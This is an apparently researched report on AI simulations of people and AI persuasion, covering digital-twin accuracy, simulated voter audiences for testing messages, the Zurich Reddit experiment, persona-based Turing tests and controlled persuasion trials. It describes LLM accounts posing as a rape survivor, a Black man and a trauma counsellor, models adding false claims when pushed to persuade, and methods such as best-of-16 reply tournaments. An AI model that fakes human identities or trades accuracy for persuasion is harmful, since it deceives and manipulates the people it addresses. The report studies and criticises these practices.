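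Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the answers drew on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
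| Nothing (random numbers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. It raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still low. Squared, it means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins could place someone in roughly the right region of the scale, mostly because the model had already learned how Americans tend to answer, but they were poor at predicting how one person differs from the next.

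Park and colleagues reported far higher correlations, partly because the two teams calculated them differently. Park's team correlated answers across questions for one participant at a time. If nearly everyone agrees strongly that schools matter, is lukewarm about higher taxes and rejects littering, a twin that gives these same three answers for every participant will correlate almost perfectly with each of them. But its answers won't show who favours higher taxes more than others do. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across participants for one question at a time, which reveals this failure.

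The difference in measures does not fully explain the difference in results. In the Stanford study, simulations based on interviews scored 14 points higher on the same measure than those based on demographic facts, whereas Peng's 500 answers gave almost no improvement over demographic facts. One likely reason is that interviews contain more information than questionnaires. When Park's team built simulations of 100 participants from their other survey and game results, leaving out closely related questions, normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey was only 0.76. The questions also differed, since the General Social Survey covers fairly settled attitudes, while many of Peng's studies asked people to react to something they had never seen.

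Peng and colleagues also objected that outsiders could not tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revised Stanford paper partly answers this. The researchers compared nearly 55,000 pairs of interview and survey questions, found 27 survey questions that matched or nearly matched something in the interview, and removed them for a robustness check. A person can still reveal an answer without being asked the question, but an impersonator would learn it the same way.

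Newer models have not removed every distortion. Peng and colleagues found that their twins varied too little, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups worse than others, had ideological biases and behaved too rationally. The Stanford team has since rerun its simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the simulated people still behaved much too rationally in the economic games, even when the model had richer information about each person. The team suggests adding records of observed behaviour, such as everyday computer use collected with consent. If that works, a company or government that already holds such records would have better material for copying someone than any interviewer.

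### Simulated people as a test audience

Simulated people can also serve as a test audience. A campaign can write twenty versions of a message, show each to a thousand simulated voters, keep the version with the best predicted response and repeat the process before any real voter sees the message. A health ministry could do this with vaccination leaflets. Covert operations have a further reason to test this way, because a failed test leaves nothing on a platform for investigators to find.

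Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour and, according to Peng and colleagues, recently raised $100 million. Aaru, another company in this business, raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion in December 2025. Park's team collected its data before Simile existed and has ruled out using them commercially. Despite investors' interest, the revised paper concludes that its findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

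The builders of one simulator give a good idea of what such products can do at present. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop or a single graphics card and needs no interviews or individual records. It measures error by total variation distance, which compares the shares *p* and *q* that choose each answer in the real and simulated surveys:

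distance = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

If real answers split 50–30–20 and simulated ones 55–28–17, the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.05, so 5% of respondents would have to change their answer for the two to match. The builders compared their system with simply using the national figure. On questions held back from training, the system's distance was 0.0449 and the national figure's was 0.0556.

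The builders report this as a 19% smaller error, which is an improvement of about one percentage point. The questions came from survey families that the system had seen in training. On new questions, it did worse than two models that run on a provider's servers, with a distance of 0.0468 against their 0.0369 and 0.0331. But it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than those two models.

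Digital twins have done worse in independent tests. The Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, surveyed digital twins and compared the results with its own polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

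Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that accuracy depends heavily on how familiar a question is. Their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and more data and bigger models did not help. All three work with Verasight, which sells surveys of human beings and so has an interest in this result, but the pattern fits what Peng's team found with new material. It also makes simulation less useful for message testing, because a campaign has little reason to simulate answers to questions that pollsters ask every week.

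Adding more simulated people does not fix such errors, because the new ones would repeat them. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. A random sample of *n* real people has a typical error of 1/√*n* standard deviations, which shrinks as the sample grows. The twins were therefore about as informative as eight real people (1/0.352²), which Peng and colleagues round to ten.

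A campaign might reasonably reply that it wants to know which of two messages works better, and that an error common to both cancels out. Experiments are the best way to check this. In the 2024 Stanford study, the same four of five experiments produced a significant effect in both the human and the simulated participants. The effect sizes correlated at 0.98, which looks excellent.

But that correlation comes from only five data points, one of them far larger than the rest. In standard deviations, the effects in real people were 9.45, 0.90, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.04, and the simulated effects, in the same order, were 12.59, 2.98, 1.48, 2.97 and 0.09. Without the largest, the correlation falls to about 0.75. The simulation exaggerated every effect. It inflated the 0.33 effect ninefold, which ranked it above the 0.40 effect. A campaign that used such figures to choose between two decent messages could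 easily pick the wrong one and would overestimate its effect. The simulation would be more helpful for ruling out messages that have no effect.

### Drift into caricature

The errors are also systematic, which matters more for persuasion than their average size. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real election survey, but the answers varied less than real people's. A message that pleases most voters and infuriates a minority would look safer in such a sample than it is.

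Personas that caricature whole groups of voters can mislead a campaign. Futurism describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 percentage points. A campaign that relied on that estimate might give up on voters it could have won, or frighten supporters whose votes were never in doubt.

Simulated people who talk to each other can make this worse. In Michailidis and colleagues' simulated Twitter, every Democratic and Republican persona with a full profile described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. The resulting split along party lines was far sharper than on the real site, where one study of users who follow politicians found that 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals.

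Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way survey answers are turned into prompts. A survey makes people take a position on every topic it covers, including ones they never think about, and the prompt turns each position into a standing instruction. Adding details of everyday life to the profiles did not help. When the researchers told half of the personas that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, political division stayed the same. No version of the profiles, even without the partisan statements, matched all the real-world figures at once. The researchers suggest that interviews may work better because people then talk about what matters to them.

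Another possible remedy is to copy a real network instead of inventing one. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) reproduced Twitter networks user by user. They based each agent's character on the corresponding user's posts and activity, and used a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, to update the agents' opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the predicted opinions were off by an average of 0.150 in discussions of COVID-19 and 0.121 in discussions of the 2020 US election. The best of the older mathematical models made errors more than twice as large.

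Anyone planning to influence a particular community would find that more useful than a national sample. However, Berjawi and colleagues inferred opinions from how positive or negative the posts sounded, so an angry post in favour of vaccines could count as opposition to them. It is also easier to predict how a network's mood will develop than how it will react to a planted message. They cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg, which found that validating such simulations remained an unsolved problem, partly because researchers often judged them by how believable they looked.

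Governments have also begun to take an interest. eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* raises an objection that better accuracy would not answer: public consultation exists partly to give a voice to the people a decision affects. The Pew Research Center expects that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but it likewise regards asking real people for their views as a core point of polling.

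## What a false identity adds to an argument

An invented persona, unlike a copy of a real person, can have whatever past suits the argument, such as a prison term for a debate about sentencing or a career in counselling for a debate about abuse.

Suppose someone writes on a forum that talking about a traumatic event only makes it worse. A persona replies, "as a trauma counsellor", with a summary of a published clinical trial. Any reader can check this argument without relying on the claimed profession, and it may well be sound. Now suppose the persona replies instead, "As a trauma counsellor, I've seen dozens of clients improve once they began to talk." This reply relies on the persona's experience as evidence, but the persona has no clients, so the reply contains no evidence even if its conclusion is true.

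Many comments fall between these two. A credential can make readers less likely to look up the trial or ask whether other trials had different results. A claimed identity can also make readers reluctant to object, since few people want to tell someone who says she survived a rape that she has misunderstood the subject.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by giving them reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main accounts, and the false trauma counsellor is a good test of them.

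The definition that best fits personas treats manipulation as trickery, which means influencing people by getting them to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. Robert Noggle proposed a version of this in 1996. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The counsellor's readers hold a false belief about who is speaking, and they trust her because of it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. A common objection is that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but involve no trick. That is a problem for a general theory, but it matters less for a persona that hides what it is.

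Some philosophers say instead that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Taken literally, this definition would not cover the counsellor's comment, because her readers do think about what she says, and it is sensible to give extra weight to someone with relevant experience. A looser version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily become aware of. The counsellor's readers know that someone is trying to persuade them, but not that software chose her profession, and on an anonymous forum they cannot easily find out.

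Others describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Claiming to be a counsellor puts little pressure of this kind on a reader, but claiming to be a victim can put more, because disagreeing then looks cruel.

Many accounts of manipulation also assume that the manipulator intends to mislead, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals real reasons to the target. On that view, software that picks the reply most likely to persuade can manipulate people even if nobody told it to lie.

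The accounts differ most on the reply that cites a trial. Suppose a reader skips the opening words, looks up the trial and changes her mind because of it. The persona has deceived her about who wrote the reply, but that deception did not change her mind. On the hidden-influence account this is not manipulation, because she could see what persuaded her, while on the trickery account the operator at least attempted to manipulate her.

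Someone persuaded by a fake persona may be better off for having given up a mistaken belief. She would then have no complaint if manipulation were wrong only when it did harm, but few philosophers defend that view. Claudia Mills thinks the problem is that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and so will use a bad reason as readily as a good one. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, in which case the complaint would be about the deception or the lack of consent. Most philosophers accept that an important enough purpose can justify manipulation. A team from the University of Zurich made a similar argument for an experiment on people who did not know they were taking part.

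### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a delta (∆). From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team used semi-automated accounts to post comments written by language models, without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft the team later withdrew, describes the method.

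The software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

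For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. A language model then judged them in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted on Reddit. The team says a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
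| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personal data made little or no difference. The personalised comments beat the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Imitating successful human comments seems to have backfired, since the community-aligned replies did about half as well as the others.

All three conditions did better than the human baseline, but that comparison is less reliable. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that were later deleted. The draft does not say whether it treated the human comments the same way. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned about 70 deltas. Even if none of the 583 discarded comments had earned one, the overall rate would have been 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. So the missing posts probably cannot explain the whole gap.

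Some human comments are hasty, and no human commenter had 16 attempts and a judge to choose among them. The draft therefore also compared the results with the success rates of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic replies did better than 98.7% of these users, and better than 96.5% of a smaller group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. But these users chose which posts to answer, whereas the software answered whatever passed its filter. A delta is also only a public acknowledgement, made on a site where people go to have their views challenged. The draft reports no later check on whether the posters still held their new opinions.

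### The invented identities and the reaction

The draft does not mention that the accounts claimed to be particular kinds of people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of them. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and said he was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen how talk that sets men against women hurts the most vulnerable. The moderators' list also included an account claiming to be a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse.

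The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished. The two sides argued for more than a month, and on 26 April the moderators told their community. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) covers both sides of the dispute. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked each comment. In a later Reddit post, quoted in a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they added that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions".

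That defence doesn't address the false identities. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had claimed to be a Black man and a sexual assault survivor when this was plainly untrue. A comment can support a harmless position and still rely on an invented rape. The manual checks also weaken any suggestion that the team didn't know about the false claims, because someone on the team read them and let them through.

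The moderators, who did not object to research as such, pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method would not have answered the Zurich team's question, because a downloaded copy cannot show whether a real poster would change their mind. But this did not prevent the team from asking the moderators first, and the university's ethics board had advised the researchers to comply with the community's rules.

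The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, objecting, among other things, that the team had changed the design without a formal ethics review. They also asked the university to advise against publication. The university replied that the project "yields important insights" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning and later promised stricter reviews. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports the university's statement that the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish.

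Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company was considering legal action. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust.

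One reader of Retraction Watch's report saw little cause for concern, arguing that the words had the effect, not their source, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. Human users can also invent a past. But a pseudonym only withholds a name, and readers who accept pseudonyms may still assume that a user who describes a childhood is human.

### What the comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment for the identities it mentioned and the kinds of authority it relied on.

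It found that 42.9% of the comments adopted an identity, meaning that they claimed in the first person to be a certain kind of person, such as a veteran, an immigrant or a lawyer. It labelled 46.1% as targeting an identity, a label meant for references to the other person's characteristics. At least one of the two labels applied to 67.2% of the comments, so about 22% had both. Claims based on personal experience appeared in 64.7%, more than the share that adopted an identity, because a comment can draw on experience ("I've met construction workers who...") without stating what the speaker is.

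Only 3.9% of the comments cited education, training or professional expertise, while 74.8% referred to outside sources such as laws or research. The trauma counsellor is therefore unusual among the accounts, which relied far more on what they said they had lived through or read.

The targeting figure probably overstates how often the comments used a poster's own identity. Jaidka and Ahmed's examples include one comment labelled as targeting because it mentions teenagers, and another because it mentions American tourists and Europeans. These groups seem to be what the discussion was about rather than descriptions of the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. They tested a separate set of labels, for cognitive biases, much more thoroughly, using two human annotators and 400 examples.

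Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the results with earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum. Most comments in those studies made no claim to authority, while nearly all the comments in the archive did. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that they have not yet made the more direct comparison with human comments from the same threads.

### Why the deltas cannot show that the identities worked

The team never randomised the personas' identities, so the two sets of figures, even combined, cannot show that the personas won people over by lying about who they were. The team randomly assigned whether the models received personal data about the poster, but whether a reply began "as a Black man" depended on what the models wrote and what the judge preferred, and both could vary with the topic.

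A simple comparison could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 25% of comments on personal posts and 5% of comments on policy posts earn a delta, whether or not the commenter uses a false identity. Of 100 comments with a false identity, 80 are on personal posts, compared with 20 of 100 comments without one, and the rest are on policy posts. The comments with a false identity would then earn 21 deltas and the others 9.

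With a false identity: 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.05 = 21 deltas

Without one: 20 × 0.25 + 80 × 0.05 = 9 deltas

The comments with false identities earn more than twice as many deltas, although the identities had no effect. Comparing comments on similar topics would help, but the comments with false identities could also be warmer, longer or better argued.

The released archive cannot show what the false identities added either. It does not show which condition or model produced each comment, and it covers 1,515 threads, while the draft covers 1,061 posts. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the comments said but did not test which features earned deltas. Comparing the AI comments with human ones cannot isolate the effect of the identities, because the two differed in many other ways.

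A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same argument with or without a false credential. Researchers could run it with volunteers who know that some details may be untrue and who learn the truth afterwards. Controlled trials have measured how far conversations with AI change opinions, but that doesn't isolate the effect of a false identity, such as a claim to be a survivor.

### Whether people can tell

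According to the Zurich draft, no forum user ever raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody noticed, because people who suspected something may have moved on without saying so. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually caught 21 of the 34 accounts and hid their posts.

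Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested whether people could tell a machine from a human. In this version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two "witnesses" at once, one human and one machine, and then says which is human. Interrogators who cannot tell them apart should pick the machine as the human about half the time. In the main study, first released in 2025, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

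Some models received only a basic prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Model | 5 minutes, basic prompt | 5 minutes, with persona | 15 minutes, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
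| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |

*Share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human*

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in nearly three out of four games when it had the persona, and in about one in three when it didn't. Both versions were told to pass as human, so the 37-point difference came from the description of whom to imitate. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. This is only a small obstacle for someone running a covert account, since a few lines of instruction overcome it.

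The interrogators were not simply guessing. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human only 23% of the time, and GPT-4o with the basic prompt only 21% of the time.

However, 73% does not mean that the model is more human than people are. Interrogators compare each witness with their idea of how a person writes, and the model played a character whose prompt did best of five in Jones and Bergen's earlier trial. The human witnesses were not coached. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

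The 15-minute games came from a later study that used only Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so the drop from 73% to 59% could reflect the model, the extra time or the different participants. Both studies also tested Llama. Prolific participants chose it in 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5, and these results do not show how well people would recognise them.

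Unlike ChangeMyView users, who had no warning, the interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and had a real person beside it for comparison. But they had less to go on, because messages in the test could not exceed 300 characters, while the median Zurich comment ran to 226 words and forum users can look through an account's history. The test persona also only had to pass as a young person, whereas a false trauma counsellor might quickly be exposed by a real one who asked about her work. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues that the classical test captures only a narrow part of natural conversation, and proposes one with several humans and several AIs, which is closer to a forum thread.

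People have been better at telling humans from AI when they can hear them speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and reply in speech, human judges correctly classified 72.8% of the dialogues. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45.3%, and several labelled most dialogues as human. A text-only persona doesn't expose any vocal cues the human judges relied on.

In the text test, knowledge of language models, frequent chatbot use, age and education did not predict who would do well. Most interrogators made small talk, and half asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models are trained on so many descriptions of them. A forum user who doubts a self-described survivor and asks what it was like may therefore learn little from the answer. Interrogators did best when they typed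 nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tricks worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

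## How far conversation with an AI changes minds

The best evidence on how much talking to an AI changes opinions comes from controlled trials. Researchers ask people what they think, randomly assign whom each person talks to, and then ask again. Some trials measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, while others use a five-point scale, a donation or a signature. These measures are easy to confuse. For example, a 10-point shift in average agreement does not mean that 10 people in 100 changed their vote.

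### Against debaters and canvassers

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested language models against people who persuade professionally or in competitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which the models and human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people.

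In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, so the setting is closer to an encounter with a covert persona than most trials are. Each effect is the difference from a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

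The human persuaders ranged from random workers on Prolific to 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected workers" were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament, and the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

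| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The table probably understates how much coaching narrowed the AI's lead, because an analysis that compares each group only with the AI in the same experiment puts the AI's lead over uncoached debaters at 6.0 points.

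In the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated persuasive effect exceeded the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants, a median of 10 months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

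The conditions of the contest also favored the AI. Strangers communicated only by text, and canvassers may do better when they can speak to someone aloud or at the door. The humans could not paste in prepared passages, which kept AI-written text out of their messages but slowed them down.

### The slowed-down AI

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead).

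Limits on the AI's speed and message length reduced its persuasiveness to the level of coached champions, but no lower. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. However, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 while the number of turns stayed the same, so the drop must be due to the shorter messages.

Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments almost 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, but rated the AI itself 7.5 points more human-like. Someone running a fake account in a live chat therefore faces a trade-off, because a 300-word reply that arrives in under a second persuades well but hardly looks human. The trade-off is much smaller on a forum, because nobody can see how long a comment took to write, and long comments are normal on sites such as ChangeMyView.

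### What makes a model persuasive

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders showed no clear difference in effect. Conversations with more claims may have been more persuasive because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

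An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already suggested that claims matter to persuasion. In it, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants again rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied several features at once, including the model, the instructions and the extra training, and estimated how much each one added to persuasion.

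| Change | Points gained | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

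Model size mattered, but what developers did after the main training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The method in the second row resembles the tournament the Zurich team used on Reddit. The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who wants to avoid a company's safeguards therefore does not need a large model, though collecting tens of thousands of conversations with measured results takes considerable work.

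Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Several techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and asks questions before arguing.

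A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the British study was large enough to detect smaller differences. For a persona on social media, the 6.9 points may be the more relevant figure, because most people who see a comment never reply to it. Even that figure is probably too high, since survey participants are paid to read the message.

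### The cost in accuracy

The models could persuade people without making false claims, but they made more of them when they were most persuasive. Overall, the fact-checking software rated 81% of their claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

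They also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt and training. This would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the typical combination they tested, and by about 26 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would also produce roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one (about 30% of 22.5 claims, compared with 16% of 5.6).

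The falsehoods look more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The trade-off is not inevitable. In the contest with the debaters, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were much less accurate. But listeners give an operator little reason to choose an accurate model. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A persona that argues from invented statistics may therefore lose no credibility with the person it is talking to, although on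 a public forum somebody else might check them.

### Candidates in real elections

Views on policy proposals are fairly easy to change because many people have never thought much about them. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change views of candidates. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one side, and told everyone they were talking with an AI.

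Waldron reports results from three countries. More than 2,300 Americans took part about two months before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 national elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

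The American figures may be lower because nearly everyone had a settled opinion of Trump by then, though the experiment did not test that explanation. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. That fits the explanation, since most of them had probably thought much less about the measure than about Trump.

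Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that chatbots shifted Americans' candidate preference by 2 to 3 points on average, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. For comparison, they estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The chatbot figure measures movement on a preference scale, not changes in vote choice. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale from Trump to Harris has shifted by four points but still prefers Trump.

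Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect again came from facts. Chatbots that discussed policy persuaded more than those that discussed personality, and a chatbot that could not use facts was far less persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### The dispute over personalisation

A persona could learn its target's age, job or politics and adapt its arguments to fit. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that this tailoring makes the arguments much more effective, and one widely cited experiment appeared to confirm that.

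Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The measure was agreement with the opponent's side on a scale from 1 to 5. With the personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no such data. Odds are hard to picture, so the researchers also converted them into the chance that the AI was the more persuasive of the two, leaving out ties:

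1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

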